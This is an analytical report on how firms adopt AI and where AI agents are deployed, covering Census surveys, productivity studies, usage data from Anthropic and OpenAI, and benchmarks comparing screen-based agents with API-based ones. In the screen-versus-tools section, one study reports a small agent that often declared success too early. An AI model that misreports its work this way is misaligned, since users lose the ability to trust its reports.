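The first two comparisons can mislead because firms choose whether to use AI, and those that do may differ in ways no survey records. For the third, McElheran and colleagues looked for an instrument, which is something that affected whether plants used AI but had no other effect on their productivity. They compared plants that named a lack of AI expertise in the barrier question with plants that didn't. Most managers had held their jobs for more than five years, so their employers had probably not hired them for their knowledge of AI.

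Plants that didn't name this barrier scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use. The logarithm of their output, for a given number of workers, was 0.064 lower, a gap of about 6%. If AI is the only reason for the gap, one full standard deviation of AI use changes log output by

−0.064 / 0.083 ≈ −0.77

which is a loss of more than half. Adjusting for capital brings the loss down to 44%. The calculation multiplies a small observed difference about twelvefold, so 44% is a poor guide to what a typical adopter lost.

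It also depends on a doubtful assumption. The shares of managers naming each barrier add up to almost exactly 100%, which suggests that each manager picked one main barrier. If so, a manager who lacked expertise but worried more about cost is counted as having no shortage of expertise. Managers who name expertise may also have looked into AI more seriously, and they may run better plants for other reasons. McElheran and colleagues test for this in workshops that make small custom orders and in single-site firms, two groups in which naming expertise made no difference to AI use. Naming expertise made no clear difference to productivity in either group, as their assumption requires, but the margins of error are wide enough to include a gap as large as the one in the full sample.

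All three comparisons at least agree on the direction of the effect, and the plants that adopted AI showed physical signs of disruption. They built up stocks of half-finished goods, bought robots and cut staff. So the dip here is mostly real, whereas the J-curve in national statistics comes largely from uncounted investment.

Plants at least 25 years old had the largest estimated loss, at 68%, while the estimates for younger plants are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Many of the older plants had dropped management routines that used to work, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff. McElheran and colleagues attribute roughly half of the older plants' loss to this. An April 2025 version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) put the share at about one-third, so the exact share is uncertain. Firms that were trying to enter new markets lost less than others.

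The gains came later and were modest. Among firms that survived to 2021, one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment over the four years, 0.5% more in sales and 0.3% more in output per worker. The early loss was about 2%, so the average adopter had apparently recovered only part of it, although younger firms did better. These figures overstate the gains because they exclude firms that closed. McElheran and colleagues don't know what year each firm adopted AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasted.

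These studies come closest to isolating the effect of prior digitization with the plants behind the 44% estimate. Those plants were 60% less likely than the average plant to be highly digitized, and McElheran and colleagues suspect that their AI systems had too little data to learn from. The plants were about half as likely to be at the company's headquarters, so weak support from senior management could also explain the loss. Poor digitization didn't stop these plants from adopting AI, but if McElheran and colleagues are right about the cause, it reduced their output afterward. In the adoption rule *v* > *c* + *k*, a firm may not discover part of *c* until after it has decided to adopt.

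### Size and money as rival explanations

Large firms are more likely to digitize and more likely to use AI, and this alone can produce a hierarchy. In a hypothetical group of 900 small firms and 100 large ones, half of the small firms use cloud services and 2% use AI, while 95% of the large firms use cloud services and 40% use AI. Even if cloud services make no difference to AI use among firms of the same size, 8.6% of cloud users overall will use AI, against 2.4% of other firms, so cloud services will seem to more than triple a firm's chance of using AI.

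The real differences by size are at least as large. In the 2018 survey, the share of firms using or testing AI rose from 5.3% in the smallest size group to 62.5% among firms with 10,000 or more employees. For this kind of reason, Zolas and colleagues make no causal claim about their hierarchy. In the plant survey, plants with one standard deviation more AI had about 10% more output, but the difference disappeared when McElheran and colleagues adjusted for size, industry and a few other traits.

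The links they found between AI and newer digital tools held after adjusting for size, industry and management practices, so size can't fully explain them. Ambition and spare cash are harder to measure. An owner who likes new technology and can afford it will tend to buy cloud services, forecasting software and AI, and will seem to be progressing from one to the next even if none of these purchases made the next one easier.

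The surveys also cover an older kind of AI. A system that spots faulty parts has to learn from many pictures of the plant's own products, so the plant needs digital records before it can start. A language model is already trained, so an agent built on one needs few past records. But it must be able to read and change current ones, and none of the survey questions covered whether other software could do this. The Bureau's "digital information" includes anything from level 1, a spreadsheet that a clerk acts on, to level 3, a database that another program can update. The results could therefore overstate how much agents depend on stored data and understate how much they depend on interfaces.

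### Official figures for 2026

The Census Bureau now tracks AI through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which draws on a list of 1.2 million businesses and questions 200,000 of them every two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The AI question changed twice, so results from before and after each change are not directly comparable.

- **January 2024 to September 2025.** The Bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. The share rose from 4.6% to 10%, according to Goldschlag, an economist writing for the Economic Innovation Group.
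- **November 2025 to early October 2026.** The Bureau asked about AI in any business function, which includes marketing and office work. The share rose from 17.3% to 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, in which a consultancy republishes the Census series.
- **Since October 19, 2026.** After an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The share was 25.0% in the two weeks to November 1.

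Businesses have predicted their own AI adoption fairly well. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that from December 2025 to May 2026, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. The actual share over the following months was about the same or slightly higher.

Other surveys give much higher numbers, mainly because they ask different people. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, although the executives used it for only about an hour and a half a week. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of about 18% of firms at the end of 2025 with a survey of individuals, in which about 41% used generative AI for work.

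Some of those individuals work at firms that haven't adopted AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers at 23% of firms used it for their tasks. Of the firms that had adopted it, 57% used it in three or fewer functions. Chatbots work at any level of digitization, so this kind of use is weak evidence of whether a firm is ready for agents. The official series doesn't count agents separately.

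The change in AI use by firm size fits this account. In the 2018 survey, AI use rose with each step up in firm size. By October 2026, businesses with 250 or more employees were still well ahead at 40.7%, but those with one to four employees, at 23.3%, had slightly overtaken those with five to 19. Tiny firms seldom have elaborate systems or much data, and they seem to have adopted AI once a product was available that required neither.

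The spread of digital records can't explain much of the growth in AI adoption since 2024, because about 90% of firms already had some digital records in 2017. The biggest change in those years was in the AI available to firms. Firms' systems may also have improved, but the biweekly survey doesn't measure their quality.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Having digital records is not enough to lead a firm to adopt AI. Even if every plant that used AI in 2021 had some digital information, only a quarter of the plants with digital information would have used AI. For the whole economy in 2017, the same calculation gives about 7%.

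Whether digital records are necessary is harder to test, because so few firms have none. Predictive AI probably does require them, almost by definition, because it learns from data. But the plants with thin records show that digitization did not have to be thorough. Firms don't need records of their own to use chatbots.

The weak version of the gating claim fits these results best. Digitization looks like one of several costs of adopting AI, and a firm can either digitize beforehand or lose output after adopting. The strong and moderate versions are about whether software can act on a firm's records. The Bureau didn't ask about that, so both could still be true of agents.

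A better test would follow firms that had to digitize for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, if a government required electronic invoices from firms above a sales threshold, economists could compare firms just above it with firms just below it. The two groups would be about equally large and rich, so a later difference in their use of agents would probably come from digitization.

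## Where do agents work today, and what stops them elsewhere?

The Census Bureau doesn't count agents separately, so the best evidence on where they work comes from the companies that run the models and can sample the agents' tool calls. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026, nearly half of them for software engineering. Every other field had at most a few percent, even highly digital ones such as finance and online retail. If agents needed only digitization, finance and online retail should have had far more.

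### A million tool calls

Anthropic drew the calls at random from its public API, which thousands of customers use to build Claude into their own products. For privacy reasons, Claude read each call, along with the instructions and conversation leading up to it, and scored the call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and left out groups with too few customers.

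The sample is so large that the margin of error on each field's share is under half a percentage point. The bigger problem is that Anthropic counted calls, not jobs. Suppose a typical coding job takes 40 calls and a typical job in any other field takes 10. Then 400 coding calls come from 10 jobs and 400 calls in other fields come from 40 jobs, so software has half of the calls but only a fifth of the jobs. Anthropic acknowledges that its method gives extra weight to long chains of calls, such as repeated file edits.

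The sample also covers only one company's customers. Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers for *How are AI agents used?*. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Stein also cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, where programming accounted for 58% of the text processed. All of these counts lean toward software. Programmers publish tools on websites for programmers, whereas a bank's connector to its own ledger stays private. Software is clearly the largest field, but its share depends on what one counts.

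Anthropic estimates that 80% of the sampled calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. The true level of human oversight is probably lower, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, though some were probably tests. Anthropic can't tell whether a trade Claude orders is ever carried out.

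### The deployment overhang

Anthropic also argues that people give agents less freedom than the models could handle, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". The evidence comes from Claude Code, its agent for programmers, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. A turn lasts until the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted, and the median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly, without jumping when new models were released, so better models alone don't explain the increase. Users also seem to trust the agent more with practice. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

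The size of the overhang is unknown. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic compares the longest turns with this estimate, but points out that a model may finish the same tasks in minutes. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, while the number of users was doubling, so the trend partly reflects who was using the product.

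People have since given agents much larger jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an expert more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

An overhang would mean that something other than the model limits what agents do. One such limit may be missing access, which Anthropic measured roughly by having Claude review 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code and sort the reasons the agent had stopped.

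| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
| --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Missing access caused about one in eight stops, even in software, where agents can most easily get what they need. Most of these stops were probably brief, because a programmer who has the password can supply it. The figure is a poor guide to other work, because if an agent can't access a company's stock system, nobody starts the job and no stop appears in the data.

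### Does scattered information hold agents back?

Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index, part of a series on how people use Claude, studied business use by matching 1 million exchanges with API customers from August 2025 to tasks in O\*NET, the US government's catalog of what people do in each occupation. About 44% matched the tasks of computer and mathematical occupations. Office and administrative work came second with 10%, while sales had 4% and business and financial operations 3%. In 77% of exchanges the customer mostly delegated the task to Claude, compared with about half on Claude's chat website.

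Anthropic asked why businesses use Claude for some tasks and not others, and suggested that access to information may limit complex work more than the model's ability does. Revising a program may require reading all its code, but that code is normally stored in one place, whereas a sales strategy for a major customer may depend on things only a few salespeople know.

The statistical argument compares the length of what customers send with the length of what Claude writes back. Across about 2,000 tasks, the best-fitting line is

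ln(output length) = constant + 0.38 × ln(input length)

The 0.38 is an elasticity, so a task with 1% more input has on average 0.38% more output. A task with twice the input has about 30% more output, since 2<sup>0.38</sup> ≈ 1.3. Customers pay for every word they send, so they have a reason to send only what the task needs. Anthropic treats long outputs as a sign of complex work and concludes that complex tasks need disproportionately more context.

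The 0.38 doesn't support that conclusion, because it predicts output length from input length, whereas the claim is about how much input a task with a long output needs. Inverting the equation would imply that doubling the output takes about six times the input, but that is valid only when the two are tightly related, and input length explains only 29% of the variation in output length. The slope for predicting input from output has to be calculated separately. The two slopes multiply to the share of variation explained, so this one is 0.294 / 0.382 ≈ 0.77. Tasks with outputs twice as long therefore have inputs only about 70% longer, which means that context increases with output length, but less than proportionally.

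Length is also only a rough guide to both things it is supposed to measure. Deciding whether to grant a loan can be harder than writing a long product description, although the answer is one word. Some of the exchanges came from the middle of a session, so their inputs may include a long history that the agent built up itself. The sample contains only tasks that customers had managed to give to Claude, so it leaves out any that a firm gave up on because the information had never been written down.

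Anthropic's idea may still be right, but it needs other evidence. The ideal test would compare firms that use the same model for the same task, some with the relevant information in one system and others with it scattered across several. For its June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. When asked which of their tasks AI would never be able to do, respondents most often said that AI lacked judgment, awareness of context and a sense of the situation. These answers could mean that the model lacks information, but they could equally mean that it uses information badly.

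Price seems to matter less. In the September 2025 data, customers used Claude far more for tasks typical of computer occupations than for sales tasks, even though the computer tasks cost over 50% more. Anthropic found that, among similar tasks, those that cost 1% more had 0.29% less use. If that held for price cuts, a 10% cut would raise a task's use by only about 3%.

However, Anthropic calls the estimate preliminary, and it comes from comparing different tasks in the same month, not from observing a price change. The fee for running the model is also only part of an agent's cost. Under the adoption rule *v* > *c* + *k*, a weak response to this fee is consistent with larger costs elsewhere, but those could be the costs of preparing the environment (*c*) or of training and checking (*k*).

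### The picture in 2026

Agents spread to more kinds of work in 2026, but software kept its lead. In Anthropic's January 2026 edition, which uses data from November 2025, computer and mathematical tasks rose slightly to 46% of API records. Office and administrative work rose three points to 13%, as businesses increasingly used Claude to manage email, process documents and schedule meetings. Anthropic's March 2026 edition reports that the share of computer and mathematical tasks had grown by 14% since August 2025, which would put it at about half. Part of that growth comes from Claude Code splitting a job into many small requests that are each counted separately.

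Two other uses, sales outreach and automated trading, at least doubled their shares between November 2025 and February 2026. Sales outreach includes researching possible customers and drafting emails to them. In automated trading, Claude monitors markets and proposes investments.

Johnston and colleagues at OpenAI found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Codex was originally aimed at software developers, but its use grew fastest among people in other roles. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, since a group can grow quickly and still be small, but it does suggest that agents can be useful to people who aren't programmers.

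Stein found that tools for changing things, as opposed to reading or analyzing them, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer drove most of the rise. Stein estimates use from downloads, so some of these tools may not be in use.

### Why does software lead?

A programmer's files and tools are at level 3, so an agent can read and change nearly everything it needs. Tests can check the result within minutes. The models are very good at code, partly because AI companies have worked hard on it. Programmers also like new tools and, as Anthropic notes, can often adopt them without a complicated approval process. Each of these could explain why software leads, so we can't tell from software alone which matters most. Cases where one changes and the others stay roughly the same can help.

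Software has a large lead even on Anthropic's chat website, where access to digital environments makes little difference because chatbots work at any level of digitization. In August 2025, Anthropic matched 36% of the website's conversations to computer and mathematical tasks, compared with 44% of API exchanges. Computer and mathematical occupations make up about 4% of American employment. The lead should be small on the website if open environments were the main reason for it, so its size there points toward strong models and willing users.

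Open environments probably affect where programmers use AI. By February 2026, coding had grown to about half of API use, and Anthropic describes coding work as moving from its website to the API. Programmers seem to have first taken up chatbots for other reasons, then moved to agents quickly because their files were ready for agents to use.

#### Digital fields with few agents

Finance and online retail are two tests of whether an open environment is enough for agents to spread. Banks keep their accounts on computers, and brokers accept orders by API. An online shop's stock, orders, payments and customer messages can all be at level 3. Yet each field accounted for only a few percent of Anthropic's tool calls.

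The gap is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic sorted API exchanges by task. A bank that uses an agent to fix its payment software adds to the count for software, not finance. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) instead surveyed people who build agents about which industries their agents served. Of 69 agents in use or in a pilot, 44% served finance and banking and 48% served technology (an agent could count toward several industries). The sample probably overstates finance, since Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks and four of them work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Financial firms clearly do use agents, but they give them fewer of the actions that make up finance itself, such as approving a loan or moving a client's money.

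The table below is a rough comparison of four kinds of work that are all largely digital.

| Work | How soon can someone spot a mistake? | Can one employee start alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing software | Within minutes, if there are good tests | Often |
| Trading shares | Prices move at once, but luck can hide a bad strategy for months | Rarely at a firm, easily at home |
| Handling an online shop's refunds | When the customer complains or someone audits the accounts | Rarely |
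| Preparing health insurance approvals | Weeks later, when the insurer pays or refuses | Rarely |

An open environment evidently isn't enough to make agents common in a field. Trading most resembles software because it has open interfaces and numerical results, and private traders need nobody's permission to use agents. It is also one of the two uses whose share at least doubled. This fits the idea that quick feedback and freedom to adopt agents matter, but one case of fast growth from a low base is weak evidence.

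Mistakes also do more harm in some fields than in others. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit before anyone uses the program, but a shop that refunds the wrong customer has to ask that customer to return the money.

#### Software that agents don't write

Models that are good at code have not been enough for agents to do well in every software department. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people about software development at 12 companies, several of which make products under strict safety rules. Seven companies had got no further than assistants that help a programmer write or explain code. Four had agents for limited jobs such as reviewing changes or analyzing faults, and only one had several agents working together. At four of the 12, staff had built experimental agents that went beyond anything in regular use.

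The obstacles were mostly about information and checking. One participant said that "the agents do not have all the information." Product knowledge was scattered across code, requirements, design documents and regulations, held in different systems. Some firms used their own programming languages and hardware, which the models knew little about. Confidentiality rules kept some material on company premises, so staff had to use smaller, weaker models there.

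The second problem is that tests can show that a program runs, but not that it meets the intent of a safety regulation. Better information wouldn't have solved this. One safety-regulated company built a set of agents that worked through possible malfunctions, rated their severity and wrote a table of requirements. The company didn't deploy them because safety work requires documented limits on how a tool can behave, and nobody could provide those for a system that may answer differently each time.

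The successful uses were mostly closely related to coding, where tests, logs and automatic checks catch many errors. One company with its own programming languages and hardware used agents for code review and reportedly cut the time to fix a bug from days or weeks to hours.

The interviews covered a small group of companies found through professional contacts, and the findings rely on what participants reported. But all of the work was software development, so differences between professions can't explain why agents were given some of it and not the rest. Agents did better where they could get the information they needed and the results were easy to test. Those two conditions tended to occur together, so the interviews can't show which mattered more.

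#### Offices where nearly everyone has an agent

By contrast, staff at the companies that make the models can easily get the best ones, and their employers encourage them to use them. If agents were good only at code, the lawyers and salespeople at these companies would use them little. Johnston and colleagues report that nearly all OpenAI employees use Codex. In June 2026, the median employee in a legal job there generated 13 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025, though more text doesn't necessarily mean more useful work.

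*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Sales staff closed more deals, and the company processed more contracts per person. The same employees' output also rose over time as they adopted new tools.

Even there, the need to check their work held agents back. Nonprogrammers would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for a person. Both companies sell agents and hire unusual people, so few other firms will see the same gains soon. But their experience suggests that lawyers and salespeople elsewhere use agents less because of their surroundings,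 not only because the models are weak at their work.

The comparisons suggest that agents do so much software work mainly because it is easy to check. This explanation fits the differences between fields and within software, and the need to check work still limited the use of agents at Anthropic, where employees had them at hand. Strong models and willing users explain why programmers started early. Open environments seem to help agents take over work that a person was already doing with a chatbot, but openness alone doesn't lead people to use agents.

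### Why do projects stall?

Pan and colleagues received 306 survey responses from people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They base their main results on the interviews and 86 survey responses about agents in use or in a pilot. The biggest difficulty was getting an agent to work correctly every time. Some 38% ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

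The interviews give more detail about what went wrong.

- **Too few tests.** Seven of the 20 teams had to depend on expert reviewers while they built their own sets of test cases. Some took months to collect the data.
- **Harder tasks, more errors.** Five teams found that mistakes increased with complexity, especially when an agent had to combine different kinds of data.
- **Old systems.** For five teams, connecting to existing systems and meeting their security rules limited what the agent could do or where they could use it.

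Teams coped by limiting how much their agents did without a person. About 68% of the agents took no more than ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. Most of the teams interviewed laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent investigates computer failures but can only read the company's systems, so it writes a report and an engineer makes the repair. Another team's agent prepares requests for insurance approval. The records are digital, but the agent has no quick way to find out whether it was right, because the team learns of a mistake only when an approval comes late or money is lost.

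Old systems came up as an obstacle in only five of the 20 interviews, and they limited those projects without stopping them. This is what one would expect if poor digitization makes agents harder to deploy but doesn't prevent it. The study can't rule out that poor digitization prevents some deployments, though, because all 20 teams already had an agent running. A company that couldn't give an agent access to its systems would not have qualified. The results are also somewhat old, since the teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so reliability is probably less of a problem now.

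Some projects fail even when the technology works. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The most valuable uses often involved reorganizing people's jobs around the AI. A Taiwanese newspaper article on the same research, 自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), reports that some companies built working automation and then shelved it because staff objected, the work fell unevenly or nobody had arranged the necessary support. One law firm went back to its old process. Better access wouldn't have helped in these cases, because the software could already do the job.

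*AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), from the Czech website AI Founders, summarizes these interviews and reports that, across nearly 300 uses of AI, tools added to existing routines mostly achieved very little. The motor in the basement of the Taftville mill had a similar problem. Anthropic interviewed only its own customers, which leaves out companies that never found a use for AI or chose a competitor. But executives outside that group described similar trouble to Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, saying that most companies have bought AI tools without working out what to do next.

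### Surveys from integration vendors, and the "95%" figure

Some industry surveys give integration a much larger role. MuleSoft regularly surveys IT managers, and large majorities say that integration makes it harder to use AI. They may well be right, but MuleSoft chooses the questions and sells software for connecting business systems. Such surveys also usually ask whether integration is "a challenge", and a manager who agrees hasn't said that it stopped a project. The same manager might agree just as readily about training, security or cost. Interviews about particular projects are better evidence because people have to describe what happened, but these can involve commercial interests too. Pan and colleagues received gifts from companies including Accenture, IBM and SAP, which sell AI systems or help businesses install them.

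*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from the MIT research group Project NANDA, states in its summary that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. News outlets reported this as a 95% failure rate for corporate AI pilots, which became the best-known statistic on failure. The report draws on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses from business leaders and a review of about 300 publicly announced AI projects, and describes its findings as preliminary.

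The report's numbers don't support that version. It estimates that 60% of organizations had looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put such a tool into successful use. The 95% is the share of all organizations without a success, including the 80% that never ran a pilot. Of the organizations that did run one, three-quarters had not succeeded, which is still a high failure rate.

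Even the three-quarters figure is uncertain. The researchers didn't draw a random sample of companies, and they set a demanding standard for success, a measurable effect on the business. A pilot that was going well but hadn't finished would count as a failure. The report also gives a much higher success rate for general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which it estimates 80% of organizations had explored and 40% had put into use. A company can start using a chatbot without connecting it to anything, so one would expect roughly this difference if connecting AI to a company's systems is expensive. But tools for a particular task also have to be more accurate and require more changes to people's jobs, and the report doesn't separate these factors.

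Challapally and colleagues argue that most of the tools failed because they didn't remember feedback or adapt to the way a company worked, not because of infrastructure or regulation. Project NANDA develops technology for networks of agents that are meant to do both, so it stands to benefit if people accept this explanation.

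## Can an agent that uses the screen do without a machine interface?

Many business systems have a screen for clerks but no machine interface. By August 2026, the best agents that relied on the screen scored well above people on the most widely used test of short office tasks. They still cost more to run than agents with a good machine interface, and they complete fewer than half of long tasks without a mistake. The strong version of the gating claim, that agents can't do useful work in systems without a machine interface, was reasonable in early 2025, when agents that relied on the screen failed most office tasks.

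### From screenshot to click

A computer-use agent runs the same loop as any other agent, but it receives pictures of the screen instead of text. Suppose it has to save a document under a new name.

1. Software outside the model takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, together with the goal and the history so far.
2. The model interprets the picture and finds the "File" menu.
3. The model writes an action as text, such as "click at 34, 12", where the numbers give a position on the screen.
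4. The software performs the click, waits for the program to respond and takes a new screenshot.
5. The model looks at the new screenshot to see whether the menu opened, then chooses the next action.

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measures how long agents take to do tasks through the screen. The wait between an action and the next screenshot is typically two to three seconds, but the model takes up most of the time. At a low reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took an average of 89.5 seconds per short office task, of which only 12.7 went to performing actions and taking screenshots. It needed about six rounds per task because it often ordered several actions at once. At a higher reasoning setting, limiting it to one action per round raised the average time from 127 to 183 seconds.

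Speeding up the loop can make an agent slower. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut the wait to under 30 milliseconds, GPT-6 Astra took longer, at 99 seconds per task. In one run it opened a "Save As" window but received a screenshot from before the window had appeared, so it had to request another, which came 5.8 seconds later. Less reasoning can also slow an agent down. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 492 seconds on its low reasoning setting and 268 on medium, because on low it kept repeating actions that didn't work.

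Every step is also a chance to fail. If an agent gets each action right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes a 30-step task with probability

0.99<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.74

and a 318-step task with probability 0.04. Real agents do better than this on long tasks, because the next screenshot often shows that something went wrong and they can try again.

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 80 failed runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In 61% of them the agent got the procedure wrong, for example by doing steps in the wrong order, skipping a confirmation or stopping too soon. In the other 39%, it couldn't find the right menu or button.

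### The same task by both routes

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) counts the steps an agent needs to install an extension in the code editor VS Code. The agent needs one step with an MCP tool and at least four through the screen, such as opening the list of extensions, clicking the search box, typing the name and clicking "Install".

The difference in cost is larger than the difference in steps. AI companies charge by the token, a unit about the size of a short word, and *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts one screenshot at roughly 2,000 tokens. Agents usually resend the last few screenshots in every round so the model can see what has changed.

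Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* reports a test in which agents operated the same administration page through the screen and through an API. Using the screen took 53 steps and 551,000 tokens, while using the API took eight calls and 12,000 tokens. Reflex promotes automatically generated APIs, and it had to adjust the test before the screen agent would work at all. This is one company's example, so the 45-fold gap may be far from typical.

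### Experiments from June 2025 to November 2026

*MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 tasks in ten open-source programs, with a five-minute limit per attempt.

| Steps a person needs | Screen | MCP tools only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 5 (73 tasks) | 90% | 63% | 90% |
| 5 to 10 (83 tasks) | 72% | 52% | 75% |
| More than 10 (45 tasks) | 36% | 40% | 51% |
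| All tasks | 70.65% | 53.23% | 75.12% |

MCP tools alone did worst mainly because they lacked functions that the tasks needed, which accounted for 48% of their failures. If all of those tasks had succeeded, MCP tools alone would have scored about 76%, slightly above the screen agent's 70.65%. On the longest tasks, MCP tools did beat the screen agent, but by only two tasks out of 45. The screen agent could also run command-line instructions, so its overall score probably overstates what it could have done with only a mouse and keyboard.

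In October 2025, Jia and colleagues let agents choose at each step between the screen and 158 MCP tools. The 361 tasks came from OSWorld, a test on which agents have since outscored people. With up to 50 steps allowed, the tools raised the score of OpenAI's o3 from 12.8% to 25.2% and that of Claude 4 Sonnet from 40.1% to 43.3%. They also cut Claude's average number of steps from 24.7 to 20.1. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL gained less than a point and took more steps. The other systems gained 2 to 14 points, and those already good with the screen gained least.

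Ordinary connectors would probably have helped less. Some of the tools began as programs that o3 wrote to solve OSWorld's own tasks. Jia and colleagues turned 72 of these programs into tools and later removed tools that suited only one task, but the rest still came from a set unusually close to what the test required.

In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues compared agents that use the screen with agents that use a command line on 440 tasks in 18 programs. Both kinds of agent had the same goals, starting files and automatic checks. GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of the tasks by screen but only 24.3% by command line. The best command-line agent, which used the newer GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%.

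The machine interface was again incomplete, with commands that could satisfy only 37.6% of the checks. When Zhou and colleagues added the missing commands, the command-line score rose to 69.3%. They treat this score as an upper bound because they used the grader's requirements to decide what to add. They also barred the command-line agents from writing code or editing files directly, which agents often do in ordinary use.

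So in both of these experiments, agents did better with the screen largely because it let them do more. A program's screen normally includes everything its users need, since people have no other way to work with the program, while a machine interface includes only the functions that somebody chose to add.

Agents also have to use the tools they are given. In August 2026, Fan and colleagues tested two versions of the same small model from Alibaba on 309 OSWorld tasks, with and without MCP tools. With the tools, the version that reasons before acting improved from 30.5% to 34.5%, while the other fell from 25.4% to 19.5% because it ignored useful tools, invented names for others and often declared success too early. Even the better version called a tool in only 55 tasks, although tools were available in 230. Larger models may well do better, but connecting a tool evidently doesn't guarantee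 a benefit.

#### MCP against the command line

Both MCP and the command line are machine interfaces, and programmers disagree about which is cheaper. With MCP, the agent's software sends the model a description of every tool with each request, while a model using the command line already knows common commands from its training. In informal tests, MCP has cost from three to 35 times as much as the command line.

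*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one job on GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code. The agent had to find a reported problem, apply a supplied fix, submit it for review and do three smaller tasks. The test covered five models and seven kinds of scaffolding, the ordinary software around a model.

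Across 13 matched pairs of runs, MCP cost between 0.43 and 29 times as much as the command line, so neither was reliably cheaper. The scaffolding made a more consistent difference. Two minimal scaffoldings, which don't support MCP, completed every run and cost between a twenty-eighth and a fifth as much as the others, even when the others also used the command line. Failures were equally common with both interfaces, but failed runs accounted for 12.9% of spending on MCP runs and 2.2% of spending on command-line runs. Alier Forment and colleagues tested one programming job and ran most combinations only once. Still, their results show that MCP isn't necessary for such work, and that a badly chosen scaffolding can waste much of what a machine interface saves.

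#### The same operations by both routes

*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, November 2026) comes closest to a like-for-like comparison of screen and API. It kept the model, inputs and available operations the same and changed only the interface, so missing functions could not account for any difference in results.

| Task | API | Screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following a route through a 3D building | 83.9 | 85.2 |
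| Finding a place by asking a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Picking out parts of objects in 3D scans | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Marking described objects in videos | 95.8 | 94.6 |

The scores are out of 100, but each row measures something different, so scores can be compared only within a row. The two interfaces were never more than four points apart, and each scored higher twice.

However, these aren't office tasks. Aggarwal and Welleck built the software themselves, with an agent in mind, so its screens probably lack the hidden menus and odd conventions of an old insurance system. The tasks also require an agent to interpret images whichever interface it uses, so an API loses one of its usual advantages.

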